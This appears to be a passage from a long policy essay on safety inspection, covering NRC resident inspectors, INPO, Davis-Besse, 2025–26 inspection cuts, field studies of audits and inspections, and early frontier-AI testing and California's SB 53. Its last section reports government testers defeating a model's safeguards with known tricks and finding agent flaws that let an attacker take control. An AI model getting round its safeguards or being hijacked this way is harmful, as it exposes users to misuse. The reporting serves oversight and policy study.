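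Inspectors' training has sometimes been a poor match for their jobs. *NRC's First-line Nuclear Defenders*, a commentary from the Union of Concerned Scientists, a group critical of the industry, describes a recruit with long experience of one of the two main American reactor types whom the NRC assigned to the other. Another recruit, just out of college, did well in the course on one type and then went straight to a plant of the other type.

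### How a finding gets its color

Resident inspectors report faults to the plant's managers and to their own superiors at the NRC, who can issue orders. The agency that knows about the faults therefore also has the authority to act on them, which was not the case at the Centralia mine. The harder problem has been deciding how seriously to take each fault.

Until 2000 the NRC periodically scored plants' performance in broad areas. The owners thought the scores arbitrary, and a 1994 consultants' report for the industry called the agency's approach negative and punitive. *Recommendations to Revise the Reactor Oversight Process Baseline Inspection Program* (King, 2026), an NRC staff paper, similarly says that people regarded the old system as inconsistent, highly subjective and lacking in transparency. In April 2000 the agency replaced it with the Reactor Oversight Process, which tries to grade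 a fault by the danger it creates.

An inspector first asks whether the company failed to meet a requirement or standard that it could reasonably have met, and then whether the failure was more than minor. If it was, the NRC estimates how much the fault raised the chance of damage to the reactor core, and gives the finding a color:

| Color | Added chance of core damage | Usual response |
|---|---|---|
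| Green | Below 1 in 1,000,000 | The company corrects the fault, and routine inspection continues |
| White | 1 in 1,000,000 to 1 in 100,000 | An additional inspection |
| Yellow | 1 in 100,000 to 1 in 10,000 | A broader inspection of the underlying causes |
| Red | Above 1 in 10,000 | The most extensive inspection, with senior officials involved |

Imagine that the backup pump has been broken for 30 days without anyone noticing. With no pump, the estimated chance of core damage is higher by 6 in 100,000 per year. The added chance is therefore

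0.00006 × 30/365 ≈ 0.000005

or about 5 in a million, which makes the finding white. If the inspector had noticed the fault after five days, the finding would have been green. If nobody had noticed for a year, it would have been yellow. The broken part is the same each time, so a plant's grades depend partly on how quickly somebody looks.

Some faults, such as poor emergency planning, don't suit this calculation, so the NRC grades them by other criteria. If a green finding also breaks a regulation, the agency usually imposes no fine as long as the company fixes the problem. It reserves most fines for violations that were deliberate, obstructed its work or had actual consequences. The NRC considers white and more serious findings together with statistics that the company reports, such as the number of unplanned shutdowns. It sends more inspectors as these problems accumulate, and can order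 the plant to close if performance becomes unacceptable.

This makes the agency's reaction more predictable, and a company can check the arithmetic. But the estimates are less precise than they look. In the 1980s an NRC review found that the true chance of core damage might be ten times higher or lower than estimated. Most of the thresholds between colors are ten times apart, so an error of that size would move a finding by a whole color. The models have improved greatly since then, though they still cannot include a fault that nobody has discovered.

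### Three Mile Island and the industry's own evaluators

On March 28, 1979, a valve stuck open at Three Mile Island, a nuclear plant in Pennsylvania, and cooling water escaped from the reactor. The instrument readings confused the operators. Emergency pumps started correctly, but the operators reduced their flow to a trickle, and about half of the core melted. The containment building held, and very little radioactivity escaped. Studies over the next two decades found no increase in cancer nearby that researchers could attribute to the accident.

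Eighteen months earlier, the same kind of valve had stuck open at Davis-Besse, an Ohio plant with a reactor from the same manufacturer. Operators there had also cut back the emergency water, but the reactor was at low power and they understood the problem in time. An engineer at the manufacturer urged it to warn its other customers, but it had not done so by the time the valve at Three Mile Island stuck. The NRC had no system for spotting such patterns. A similar failure had occurred in aviation in 1974, when one airline's warning about the approach to Dulles never reached another airline.

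The NRC tightened its rules on operators' training, set up an office to analyze mishaps and put more resident inspectors at the plants. A presidential commission criticized both the agency and the industry, and called on the industry to set and enforce higher standards for itself. In December 1979 the utilities opened the Institute of Nuclear Power Operations (INPO) in Atlanta. Every company with a nuclear plant joined.

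INPO's main tool is peer review. About every two years, a team of its own staff and specialists borrowed from other utilities spends around two weeks at a plant. They watch people work, question them and compare what they see with the industry's best practice, a higher standard than the NRC's legal minimum. The team might notice that operators silence an alarm without looking up its cause, which might not break any regulation. INPO then discusses its findings with the company's chief executive, and from the 1980s it gave each plant a grade from 1 (best) to 5.

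INPO does not show its grades to the public, but at an annual meeting it tells the companies' chief executives how the plants compare. The head of a poorly graded company has to sit among people who know about the grade and could suffer from an accident at one of its plants. The utilities' mutual insurer also requires its members to belong to INPO and considers the evaluations when it sets premiums.

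American accountants had begun reviewing one another two years before INPO opened, and no large firm ever failed a review. INPO had advantages over that system. Its permanent staff did not expect a plant's employees to review them in return. It also reported to executives who had strong reason to want to know about problems at other companies' plants, because no utility could hope to gain from another Three Mile Island. An accounting firm, by contrast, might gain clients from a rival's disgrace.

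### Peach Bottom

In December 1984, INPO's evaluators found "clear evidence of declining performance" at Philadelphia Electric's Peach Bottom plant in Pennsylvania and called the problems longstanding, according to a chronology by the watchdog group Three Mile Island Alert. A year later they concluded that the decline had continued. INPO privately pressed the company's managers to act, with little result.

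In March 1987 the NRC learned that operators had been sleeping on duty in the control room, and on March 31 it ordered the company to shut down both reactors. INPO had known for more than two years that the plant was badly run but had no power to close it. The NRC had that power and had already penalized the company for violations, but even with resident inspectors on site, it had not established how badly the operators were behaving.

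INPO's pressure became much stronger after the reactors stopped. Its president, Zack Pate, told the company that Peach Bottom "was an embarrassment to the industry and to the nation," as Three Mile Island Alert quotes him, and blamed a major breakdown in management. The company had at first treated the problem mainly as operator misconduct. In 1988 its president resigned and its chairman retired. The NRC also fined the company $1.25 million, much less than the cost of buying electricity elsewhere, and let the plant restart in 1989 under new managers.

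It is hard to separate the NRC's influence from INPO's. The NRC could refuse to let the plant reopen, which gave the directors an urgent reason to listen to Pate. But a regulator may hesitate to tell a private company whom to dismiss, while other chief executives can say it bluntly. The case also understates INPO's influence on its own, because outsiders would not have heard about a private warning that persuaded another company to replace a weak plant manager without a shutdown.

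### Why the companies policed each other

Joseph Rees conducted more than a hundred interviews for *Hostages of Each Other*, the first detailed study of INPO, which he considered a powerful force behind the improvement in American nuclear safety. The book's title gives much of the explanation. Rees argued that the utilities came to understand after 1979 that an accident at the worst plant could shut down the best. Each utility also had a financial stake in the others' safety, since a 1975 law made every reactor owner liable for part of the damages from a large accident at any other plant.

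Operators needed more than fear to know what to do differently. Rees describes how INPO built a shared sense of professional duty, an "industrial morality," until it became shameful to run a plant that merely met the regulations. The industry was unusually suited to this because it had a few dozen companies, many of whose managers had served in the nuclear navy. Most of the companies also sold electricity in separate territories, so they could share technical secrets without helping a competitor. Rees also thought that INPO depended on the NRC, because companies knew that a regulator with legal powers could intervene if they ignored their peers.

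*Who the Hell is Regulating Who?* (1996), a report by the watchdog group Project On Government Oversight, was much more critical of the same period. It attacked the relationship between regulator and industry on which Rees's account depends, though it was not a reply to him. It quoted an NRC official who had complained in 1987 that the agency had needlessly given in to industry pressure and left the companies to regulate themselves. If the official was right, INPO's success may have given the NRC an excuse to do less, and so weakened the threat that made INPO effective.

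Secrecy is another difficulty. INPO argues that people speak more freely when their words will not appear in a newspaper or a lawsuit. In 1992 a federal appeals court let the NRC withhold INPO reports from a public interest group, partly because the industry had supplied them voluntarily. Confidentiality may well make the reports more candid, but outsiders, including people who live near the plants, must take much of INPO's record on trust.

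American plants became more reliable after 1979. How much INPO contributed is less certain, because the NRC rewrote its rules in the same years and owners learned that a well-run plant makes more money. Every company also joined INPO, which leaves no non-members to compare. The chemical industry offers a rough comparison. After the Bhopal disaster of 1984, it set up a self-regulation program that initially had no outside inspection or penalties. In a study published in 2000, Andrew King and Michael Lenox found that the program's members reduced their toxic emissions more slowly than other chemical companies. That supports Rees's view that peer pressure needs to be backed by enforcement.

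### The hole at Davis-Besse

Resident inspection had its most severe test at Davis-Besse, where the valve had stuck in 1977. In March 2002 workers repairing a cracked fitting on top of the reactor found a hole about the size of a pineapple in its lid. Cooling water containing boric acid had leaked through the crack for years, and the acid had eaten through more than six inches of steel. Only a thin stainless steel lining, not designed for the purpose, was holding back water at more than 2,000 pounds per square inch. If it had burst, the reactor would have begun losing coolant faster than Three Mile Island had.

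Two NRC inspectors normally worked at the plant. The lid sat under insulation inside the containment building, and they could get to it only during shutdowns. But there were signs of corrosion elsewhere. Boric acid kept coating the building's air coolers, and rust-colored particles clogged filters so quickly that workers had to change them about every other day. Inspectors knew about some of these signs but treated them as separate maintenance nuisances. Congress's auditors later concluded that the NRC should have found the corrosion but missed it because its inspections and assessments left it with incomplete information.

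The plant's grades were good throughout. Inspectors had written no serious findings, and its reported statistics were green because a slowly thinning lid causes no unplanned shutdowns. INPO's evaluators had also visited and missed the problem. The company misled the NRC about how well it had examined and cleaned the lid. In 2006 it admitted this and paid $28 million in a settlement with the Justice Department.

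Lack of information was only part of the problem. In 2001, after another plant had found cracks of this kind, the NRC asked the owners of vulnerable reactors to look for them by the end of the year. Davis-Besse's owner wanted to wait until a planned shutdown in the spring. NRC staff drafted an order to close the plant, then accepted a mid-February shutdown instead. The agency's inspector general found that concern about the cost to the company had strongly influenced this decision, and that the NRC had in effect demanded proof of danger before it would act. The NRC could hardly have obtained that proof without shutting down the reactor to inspect it.

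Living near a plant therefore gives an inspector many more chances to notice something, but does not ensure that the inspector will understand it. It may even make some signs harder to see, because somebody who passes a dirty filter every week gets used to it. A corrosion specialist visiting for two days with several years of filter records might have done better. Inspectors also need superiors who welcome bad news. The Union of Concerned Scientists' *NRC Safety Culture* (2017) argued that a sizable part of the NRC's workforce did not trust its management, a fault the agency had required many plant owners to correct.

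International nuclear inspectors had faced a simpler version of the problem. The International Atomic Energy Agency checks that countries do not divert civilian nuclear material to weapons, but until the 1990s its inspectors concentrated on material and sites that governments had declared. They visited Iraq regularly in the 1980s and reported nothing wrong, while Iraqi scientists worked on enriching uranium for a bomb, partly in other buildings at a complex the inspectors visited. The program came to light after the Gulf War of 1991. The agency already had the right to ask for special inspections of undeclared places but had seldom used it. In 1997 it approved an Additional Protocol, which binds only the countries that accept it. Those countries must describe much more of their nuclear industry, and inspectors can enter any building on a nuclear site, sometimes at two hours' notice, and take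 samples elsewhere to look for traces of secret work.

### Fewer inspections from 2025

The NRC's inspection system has changed more since 2025 than at any time since it introduced the colors. The ADVANCE Act of 2024 required the agency to become more efficient. In May 2025 President Donald Trump ordered it to revise its regulations, set deadlines for licensing reactors and reduce what the order called unnecessary burdens. The next month he dismissed a commissioner, Christopher Hanson, which raised doubts about how independent the agency could remain. Acharya (2026), in *‘Independence does not mean isolation’*, reports the defense given by the current chairman, Ho Nieh, who also said soaring demand for power required regulators to license reactors more quickly.

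On March 25, 2026, the commissioners approved a new inspection program. Together with earlier changes and a separate security plan, it cuts routine inspection hours by 38%, from about 2,000 a year at a typical two-reactor site. The Nuclear Energy Institute, the industry's lobby group, puts the remaining total at just over 1,200 hours in *NRC Modernization is a Welcomed Change*, and adds that no other country requires two full-time resident inspectors at every plant.

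The NRC kept that requirement. The residents will take over some work from regional specialists, who will visit less often. *Staff Requirements* (Herrera, 2026) records that a large engineering inspection will take place every three years instead of annually. The inspection that checks whether a company fixes the faults it finds will also take place every three years, with two fewer people on the team. NRC's *Backgrounder on Realizing Efficiencies in the Reactor Oversight Process* says that inspectors will do some of their work remotely and record fewer findings of very low significance, although companies must still correct every violation.

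Solid evidence supports the cuts. King, who heads the NRC's staff, reports that the number of events that could have led toward core damage has fallen by about 60% since 2000. Since 2020, emergency shutdowns have occurred at about half their earlier rate, despite a slight recent rise. These figures are better evidence than a count of findings because they don't depend much on how hard inspectors look. Routine inspection hours had meanwhile fallen by only 7%. If plants are so much safer, it is reasonable to ask whether they need nearly as many hours as in 2000.

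Davis-Besse is the obvious reason for caution, because its figures were also good. The staff looked for inspections that seldom find problems, and one proposal was to spend less time reviewing boric acid corrosion. Inspectors may find little because owners have dealt with the danger, but owners may have done so because they expected an inspector to check. Recording fewer minor findings could also make it harder to notice that several small problems have the same cause. At least one staff member formally objected to the way the new program will screen minor findings, but the NRC has kept the objection and its reply confidential.

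According to Herrera, the commissioners told the staff that they could restore inspections if safety declines significantly. The commissioners also want a review of the combined effect of all the changes, which the staff aim to finish in December 2028. After that they may revise the agreement on how the NRC and INPO work together. But a decline would have to become visible first, and corrosion at Davis-Besse stayed hidden for longer than the time left until the review is due.

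Security inspections are shrinking further, as the commissioners voted in April to halve the resources for them. The NRC has long staged mock attacks on plants to test the guards. Nuclear News' *NRC approves overhaul of FOF inspections, baseline security programs* (2026) reports that by 2028 the companies will run these exercises themselves while the NRC observes. This is similar to how the Federal Aviation Administration delegates work to Boeing.

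The agency also has fewer people to do this work. Between July 2024 and June 2026 it had a net loss of about 500 staff, mostly through voluntary retirement, according to *Nuclear Power*, a report by the Government Accountability Office, which audits federal agencies for Congress. The 2024 Act had given the NRC new powers to hire quickly and pay more, but in two years it had used them only to give performance bonuses to 18 employees. It also planned to move staff from inspection to licensing because it expects many applications for new types of reactor.

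In September 2026 senators asked whether anyone had worked out the combined effect of the reforms. In their letter, published by the Senate Appropriations Committee (2026), they counted 27 sets of new rules affecting 47 regulations and asked for the reasons behind each change and any formal objections from staff. That month the NRC also proposed a broad revision of its rules for licensing and overseeing reactors (Law360, *NRC Targets Red Tape In Broad Overhaul Of Reactor Regs*).

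In November the agency narrowed the work of the Advisory Committee on Reactor Safeguards, the panel whose warning the AEC had overridden in 1956. Newsroom America's *NRC Streamlines Advisory Committee Role to Speed Advanced Nuclear Licensing* (2026) reproduces the announcement. According to the announcement, the committee will concentrate on new designs and significant safety questions so that the NRC can meet its licensing deadlines. The committee's chairman, Greg Halnon, supported the change. The Lake Erie reactor would still have qualified for review as a new design, but Davis-Besse, where the lid corroded, was a familiar type of reactor that had been running for more than twenty years.

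## From the 2010s: field studies of what inspection and audit change

INPO's effect is hard to measure because there are no non-members to compare, and studies of mine inspectors and the PCAOB face much the same problem. Even where a monitor visits only some firms, simply comparing them with the rest is misleading, because inspectors usually go where something has already gone wrong. A factory that has just had its worst year for accidents will probably have a better one next year, whether or not an inspector comes.

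Since the 2010s, economists have looked for groups of firms that differed little except in how closely they were monitored. In some studies, the researchers or the regulator randomly chose which firms to monitor more closely. In others, the difference came from an accident of law or politics, as when a bank supervisor moved its office and most of its supervision staff resigned.

### Auditors whom the polluter neither chose nor paid

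In 1996 the High Court of Gujarat, an industrial state in western India, required factories likely to pollute heavily to submit an audit of their emissions every year. Each factory hired and paid its own auditor, as companies do in financial audit. The auditor was supposed to visit three times a year, take samples of air and waste water, and report to the state's pollution control board. By 2009 the board, the factories and the auditors agreed that the reports were unreliable. Factories paid an average of about 24,000 rupees (roughly $480) for an audit, but a proper audit of a textile plant cost about 40,000, so some auditors were evidently not taking all the samples.

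Duflo, Greenstone and colleagues (2013), in *Truth-telling by Third-party Auditors and the Response of Polluting Firms*, worked with the board to test a different arrangement at 473 plants, mostly textile factories, around Ahmedabad and Surat. They chose about half the plants at random. For two years they randomly assigned auditors to these plants and paid the auditors from a central fund, at 45,000 rupees per audit in the first year. Engineers from independent colleges made unannounced visits to repeat a fifth of the readings, usually within a couple of weeks. In the second year the auditors' pay also depended on how closely their readings matched the engineers'. The most accurate half earned 52,500 rupees per audit and the least accurate quarter 35,000.

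The other plants went on hiring their own auditors. Toward the end of the second year, the engineers repeated readings at a sample of plants in both groups:

| | Plant chose and paid its auditor | Random auditor, central payment, re-checks |
|---|---|---|
| Readings within the legal limit, according to auditors | 85% | 67% |
| Readings within the legal limit, according to engineers | 56% | 62% |
| Gap between the two | 29 points | 5 points |
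| Soot and dust readings just below the limit, according to auditors | 73% | 39% |
| Soot and dust readings just below the limit, according to engineers | 19% | 14% |

Under the old arrangement, auditors reported soot and dust readings between 75% and 100% of the legal limit for almost three-quarters of plants. A reading in that range attracts no attention, and inventing one costs less than taking a sample. Auditors seem to have invented readings even for some very clean plants, which they reported as just within the limit. The new arrangement removed about four-fifths of the false reports of compliance without replacing the auditors. Several audit firms worked in both groups at once and reported more pollution where the central fund paid them.

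About six months after the last audits, plants with the new arrangement were also polluting less, by an average of 0.21 standard deviations, almost entirely because their waste water was cleaner. For a common measure of water pollution, that would be a reduction of about 43 milligrams per liter, more than the legal limit of 30. Yet the share of readings within the limits barely rose, because the dirtiest plants made most of the cuts and many of them remained over the limit. The average reduction also depends heavily on a few extreme readings, and falls to 0.11 standard deviations if the top 1% are capped. However, those plants had bad records and the readings were probably genuine.

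The experiment is strong evidence against letting firms choose and pay their auditors without checks, but it does not show that central payment alone would be enough. The researchers made all the changes at once, and they thought the parts depended on one another. Without re-checks, for instance, an auditor could take both the central fee and a bribe. But reported pollution jumped when the accuracy bonus began, which suggests that the bonus mattered. Two years may also be too short to show whether factories would eventually corrupt the engineers. Duflo and colleagues suggest that assignments in financial audit might have to last longer than a year, because a new auditor needs time to learn a client's books.

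### Foreign auditors beyond the PCAOB's reach

Financial regulators have not tried anything like the Gujarat scheme, but researchers have still been able to study the inspection of auditors. The PCAOB must also inspect foreign auditors of companies registered with the SEC, but some foreign governments refused to let its inspectors in. *Does PCAOB inspection access improve audit quality?* (Lamoreaux, 2016) compared foreign auditors the board could inspect with those it could not.

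Auditors the board could inspect were more likely than those it could not to warn that a client might not survive and to report serious weaknesses in clients' internal controls. Their clients' accounts also showed fewer signs that managers had manipulated profits. The two groups showed no observable difference before the inspections began, and the pattern held whether or not a country had its own audit regulator. However, governments decided which auditors the board could inspect, so another change in the cooperating countries could explain part of the result. The measures are also indirect, because an extra warning is an improvement only if the client deserved it, and an auditor who expects an inspection may simply become more cautious.

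Fung, Raman and Zhu (2017), in *Does the PCAOB international inspection program improve audit quality*, studied companies in 55 countries that were not listed in the United States but used foreign auditors registered with the PCAOB. The quality of these companies' audits improved after the board first inspected the auditor, by more than the threat of inspection could explain. The board's inspectors review audits of companies listed in the United States, so the auditors apparently carried better habits over to their other audits.

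### When more inspections added little

Gujarat's pollution board also sent its own inspectors to factories. In *The Value of Regulatory Discretion*, Duflo, Greenstone and colleagues (2018) doubled the inspection rate for a random group of plants, without letting officials direct the extra visits to plants they suspected. In a 2014 version of the study, Duflo and colleagues reported that these plants became more than twice as likely to receive an inspection and a citation, the usual measures of a regulator's activity. But the board did not find any additional extreme polluters, meaning plants that emitted at least five times the limit, and compliance rose only slightly.

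The board's penalties help explain this. According to its records, which the researchers had collected for the audit experiment, the board threatened to close a plant or cut off its utilities in fewer than 10% of cases where a reading was up to one and a half times the limit, and in more than 70% of cases where it was above ten times the limit. Plants visited at random usually polluted too little to face a serious penalty.

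When officials could choose which plants to inspect, they visited half of them less than once a year and those they expected to be dirtiest up to ten times a year. Duflo and colleagues estimate that inspections chosen this way cut three times as much pollution as the same number of random ones would. This estimate is less certain than the finding about extra visits because it comes from a model of how plants and officials behave, calibrated partly on the experiment. The study also found that the officials who chose these inspections had poor information about plants' pollution, and concluded that better monitoring would reduce emissions.

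For the same reason, it is hard to judge the effect of the NRC's 38% cut in routine inspection hours from the total alone. The effect depends on which hours the agency cuts and whether its staff can tell in advance which plants need those hours.

### Random safety inspections in American workplaces

Random inspections achieved more in California. Between 1996 and 2006, the state's workplace safety agency, Cal/OSHA, randomly chose some firms in dangerous industries for inspection. *Randomized government safety inspections reduce worker injuries with no detectable job loss* (Levine, Toffel and Johnson, 2012) compared 409 of these firms with 409 others in the same industries and regions. The study used workers' compensation claims instead of firms' own injury logs, because inspectors often make firms keep fuller logs, which can make a safer factory appear more dangerous.

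The inspected firms had 9.4% fewer injuries, and the cost of injuries fell by 26%. Levine told a House subcommittee that the improvement appeared to last at least five years, the longest period studied. Inspected firms were about as likely as the others to survive, and the study found no loss of jobs or sales. But the sales estimate was imprecise, and consistent with anything from an 8% fall to a 9% rise.

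The study is less of an experiment than its title suggests. The researchers did not have the list from which Cal/OSHA drew its firms, so they selected the comparison firms themselves. Inspectors also had some freedom to skip firms on the list. A US Department of Labor review therefore classed the design as nonexperimental and rated the evidence that inspections caused the improvement as moderate.

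The same three researchers later studied a federal program that chose inspections by a proper lottery. The study covered 13,251 workplaces with very high injury rates, from which the Occupational Safety and Health Administration (OSHA) drew its inspections between 2001 and 2010. According to *A randomized controlled trial of workplace health and safety inspections*, a summary by Arnold Ventures, the philanthropy that supported the work, workplaces that OSHA selected had 3% fewer injuries serious enough to keep someone off work in the year of selection and the next three. The reduction was 4% for those it actually inspected. If inspections had no effect, chance would produce a difference this large about 7% of the time, slightly more often than the usual standard allows.

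The published version, *Improving Regulatory Effectiveness through Better Targeting* (Johnson, Levine and Toffel, 2023), gives a larger figure, estimating that each inspection prevented 2.4 serious injuries over five years, a fall of 9%. The estimates probably differ partly because OSHA inspected 24% of the comparison workplaces within three years anyway, so a simple comparison understates the effect. But the researchers had committed to the simpler analysis before seeing its result, which left them less room to choose a method that produced a favorable result. A cautious reading is that an inspection prevents between 4% and 9% of serious injuries at a dangerous workplace.

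Li and Singleton (2017), in *The Effect of Workplace Inspections on Worker Safety*, used another feature of the same federal program, which was more likely to inspect workplaces whose injury rates exceeded a cutoff. They compared workplaces just above and just below the cutoff, which should otherwise be nearly identical. They estimated that for every 100 full-time workers, an inspection prevented 1.6 injuries or illnesses that made an employee miss work or change duties. The Maxwell School at Syracuse University, where Singleton teaches, notes that the effect was clearest in manufacturing and weaker in health services.

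These results can be consistent with the disappointing inspections in Gujarat. The extra visits there were added to existing ones, whereas the Californian comparison firms had gone at least two years without an inspection when the researchers matched them. A first visit may reveal that a machine lacks a guard, while a second would only confirm it. The American findings on targeting also match those from Gujarat. Johnson and colleagues calculate that OSHA could have prevented up to twice as many injuries by sending its inspectors where a statistical model predicted the largest benefit, and nearly as many by sending them where it predicted the most injuries.

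### Savings institutions that lost their supervisors

In 1983 the Federal Home Loan Bank of Little Rock, Arkansas, a government-sponsored bank, supervised almost 500 savings and loan associations across five states. These associations take deposits and traditionally lend the money to home buyers. Texas politicians had wanted the bank's office for decades, and that September it moved to Dallas at a few months' notice, creating a natural experiment. Of the 48 employees in the supervision division, 37 resigned, including its chief. Two field supervisors remained to cover 550,000 square miles.

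Because the rules stayed the same, Kandrac and Schlusche (2021), in *The Effect of Bank Supervision and Examination on Risk Taking*, could compare federally chartered institutions in this district with others that faced the same limits on loans and capital but still had normal supervision. In a 2018 draft, they found that the less supervised institutions raised the share of their assets in risky real estate investments by about 7 percentage points. These institutions also grew faster and used accounting tricks to inflate their reported capital. Commercial banks in the same states, which had different supervisors, did none of this, so the regional economy is an unlikely explanation.

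In 1986 officials in Washington sent 250 examiners and supervisors from around the country to conduct intensive examinations, according to Bank Director's *When All the Examiners Left*. A 2017 version of the study by Kandrac and Schlusche reports that the additional risk-taking then stopped. By then the institutions had already made the bad loans. More of the district's institutions failed, and each failure cost the deposit insurance fund more, partly because insolvent institutions had stayed open longer.

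In 1980 and 1982 Congress had allowed these institutions to make riskier kinds of loans, so they had unusual opportunities to misbehave just as their supervisors left. This limits how far the finding applies elsewhere. Kandrac and Schlusche also worked for the Federal Reserve, which supervises banks and so has an interest in showing that supervision works, but the comparison with commercial banks makes the finding hard to dismiss.

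It is harder to say whether the district suffered from a loss of insight or of oversight. Examiners checked the books for violations but could not ask for corrections or judge what a loan was worth. Supervisors read the examiners' reports, visited the institutions, assessed the managers and pressed directors to change course. Formal orders had to come from Washington. After the move, some examiners were still collecting facts and Washington could still issue orders, but most of the people who connected the two had left. Centralia's inspectors and officials had been similarly disconnected, although nobody there had resigned.

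Later evidence from larger banks suggests that more supervision can help even where some already exists. The largest banks in each Federal Reserve district get extra attention from supervisors, so a bank that gets it in one district might not get it in another. In *The Impact of Supervision on Bank Performance*, Hirtle, Kovner and Plosser use this difference to compare similar banks. Those among the largest in their district held safer loans than similar banks elsewhere and coped better with downturns in particular industries, without growing more slowly or earning less.

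### Examiners with desks inside the bank

More supervision may do less good if supervisors come to share the outlook of the banks they oversee. The Federal Reserve Bank of New York stationed teams of examiners at the largest banks. In 2009 it asked David Beim, a finance professor at Columbia University, to work out why its supervision had fallen short before the financial crisis. Beim interviewed staff and described a culture in which supervisors deferred to the banks and hesitated to voice concerns or contradict colleagues. Examiners with excellent access could therefore learn about a problem without anyone acting on it.

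Beim's report is the best-known evidence of capture among resident examiners, but it cannot establish that being stationed at the banks made them deferential. The staff were looking back after a disaster, and Beim had no comparison group of examiners who visited the same banks but were not based there. Staff at a regulator's own headquarters could also become reluctant to contradict colleagues.

Keeping supervisors at a distance also has drawbacks. CLS Blue Sky Blog's *Does Local Supervision Affect Banks’ Risk Taking?* (2017) describes a study of regulators' field office closures. After the closures, banks relied more on borrowed money, especially where the drive between the bank and its supervisors became longer. The researchers think that nearby supervisors pick up information that financial statements do not easily convey, such as whether a manager understands the risks. The study supports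 having supervisors near banks, but not necessarily inside them.

One compromise is rotation, which the NRC requires of its resident inspectors after seven years. But the replacements have to be equally strict. Kandrac and Schlusche cite research by Agarwal and colleagues, who found that banks with a lenient supervisor put off correcting problems until a stricter one arrived.

### Publicity and the penalties behind it

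Charles Francis Adams and Theodore Roosevelt had to believe in the power of publicity largely without evidence. An economist was able to measure it after OSHA began issuing press releases in 2009 about workplaces whose fines reached a cutoff, $40,000 in most regions and $45,000 in the rest. OSHA did not announce the cutoff, so firms could not easily keep their fines below it.

That April, before OSHA applied the rule nationwide, its southeastern office had used a similar one. It fined a poultry plant in Gainesville, Georgia, $73,275 and publicized the missing guardrails and unsafe wiring. The local newspaper carried the story the same day. Nearby employers would have seen it. To test whether such stories changed their behavior, Johnson (2020), in *Regulation by Shaming*, compared the neighbors of workplaces with fines just above the cutoff to the neighbors of those just below it.

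The American Economic Association's *Regulation by shaming* (2020) reports that a press release led to 73% fewer violations at other workplaces in the same industry within about three miles. Serious accidents also fell. The published paper equates one press release with 210 extra inspections, but a 2017 draft by Johnson reported the same fall in violations and equated it with at least 40. The 210 figure therefore deserves less weight than the 73%. The difference must lie mainly in how Johnson converted the fall in violations into a number of inspections.

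The improvement was detectable only where labor unions were strong, whether or not the particular workplace had one. Workers elsewhere could read the same newspaper but had little bargaining power. Johnson concludes that employers feared what their workers would do with the news.

Of these studies, Johnson's comes closest to testing the effect of knowledge without additional enforcement, because workplaces on either side of the cutoff had received almost the same fine. But each press release announced a government penalty, which some managers may have taken as a sign that OSHA was cracking down. Johnson also cites a 2005 study by Shimshack and Ward, which found that pollution inspections ending in a fine substantially reduced violations across the state, while those without a fine had no detectable effect.

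Most of the other monitors were also backed by penalties. Gujarat's board had disconnected about a tenth of the audited plants from their utilities in the year before the experiment, Cal/OSHA enforced binding safety rules, and the PCAOB could bar an audit firm from the American market. The studies show that better information can change what firms do when someone can already punish them. None of them tests a monitor without penalties to back it, such as the federal inspectors who entered American coal mines in 1941.

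## 2023 to mid-2026: voluntary testing and disclosure laws for frontier AI

The first outside examinations of frontier AI models were not backed by penalties. On July 21, 2023, seven American companies, including OpenAI, Anthropic, Google and Meta, promised the White House that independent experts would do some of the pre-release testing of their models. They also promised to share information about risks and to report publicly what the models could and could not do. Eight more companies joined that September, but nobody had authority to check whether the companies kept these promises.

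On October 30, 2023, President Joe Biden added a legal duty to report through an executive order. Congress had passed no law on frontier AI, so the order relied on the Defense Production Act, a Korean War-era law that lets the government demand information from industry. The reporting duty applied to companies that trained a model with more than 10²⁶ arithmetic operations, which was more than any known model had used by then. They had to tell the Department of Commerce about the training, the model's protections against theft and the results of its safety tests. The order did not require the model to pass those tests, so a company could still release it after reporting an alarming result.

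President Donald Trump revoked the order on January 20, 2025, his first day back in office. The reporting duty had lasted less than fifteen months, and a rule that would have made the reports quarterly never took effect. Congress took decades to give coal inspectors a right of entry, but because that right was set by statute, no president could revoke it by order.

### Government institutes that tested by agreement

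Britain opened its AI Safety Institute in November 2023, and the United States soon set up a counterpart inside the Commerce Department's standards agency. The British body is now called the AI Security Institute, and the American one is now called the Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI). Neither had a right of entry, so they negotiated access with each company. OpenAI and Anthropic signed agreements with the American institute in August 2024.

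The institutes' staff tested whether a model could help someone hack a computer network or make a biological weapon, and whether a determined user could get around its safeguards. In late 2024 they jointly tested a new version of Anthropic's Claude 3.5 Sonnet and found that publicly known tricks defeated its safeguards in most of their tests. Anthropic had already released the model by the time they published this. The company alone made that decision, having judged that the model was not capable enough to need stronger protection, and it may well have been right.

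A case from 2025 is more encouraging. CAISI's testers found two flaws in ChatGPT Agent, an OpenAI product that operates a computer for its user. An attacker who combined them could have taken control of the computer systems the agent was using. OpenAI fixed the flaws within one business day. It had good reason to, because they endangered its own customers and cost little to fix. It is much harder to predict what a company would do if a finding were serious enough to justify canceling a launch.

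### What California requires under SB 53

In 2024, California's legislature passed SB 1047, a stronger bill than the later SB 53. It would have required leading developers to undergo yearly outside audits and to be able to shut their models down. Eight of the state's members of Congress told Governor Gavin Newsom that the dangers behind the bill were "hypothetical," according to Mission Local, a San Francisco news outlet. Newsom vetoed it and asked a group of experts for advice. *The California Report on Frontier AI Policy* (2025), which they wrote in response, recommended a "trust but verify" approach, and Newsom signed SB 53 in September 2025.

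The law, reproduced in AGORA's *California SB 53 September 2025* (2025), uses the same threshold of 10²⁶ operations as Biden's order. Its heaviest duties apply to developers with more than $500 million in yearly revenue. Each must publish a framework explaining how it identifies and addresses catastrophic risks, uses outside assessors and protects unreleased models from theft. With each new model, it must publish summaries of its risk assessments. It must also send the state's Office of Emergency Services confidential summaries of the risks from using its models internally, every three months or on another reasonable schedule it chooses.

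SB 53 does not set a level of safety. A company could write a framework that tolerates a lot of risk and comply with the law by following it. But a company that breaks its own framework, or makes a materially false statement about it, now faces a civil penalty of up to $1 million per violation, so the law has more force than the promises of 2023. The penalty also gives companies a reason to keep their frameworks vague, because vague commitments are harder to violate.

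Developers must report a "critical safety incident" to the Office of Emergency Services within 15 days. If the incident poses an imminent risk of death or serious injury, they must tell a suitable authority, such as the police, within 24 hours. The definition is narrow. For example, developers have to report the theft of a frontier model's weights (the numbers that make up the trained system) only if it results in death or injury, when the police would probably already know that something was wrong.

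Legislators had considered a broader law. According to a California State Assembly staff analysis, one draft required annual outside audits of whether developers followed their own frameworks, with a delay so that enough auditors could enter the business. The final law doesn't require these audits. According to a later Assembly analysis, legislators also made concessions by cutting the maximum penalty from $10 million, limiting some kinds of reportable incident to those that cause actual harm, and dropping a requirement to publish risk assessments for models in internal use.

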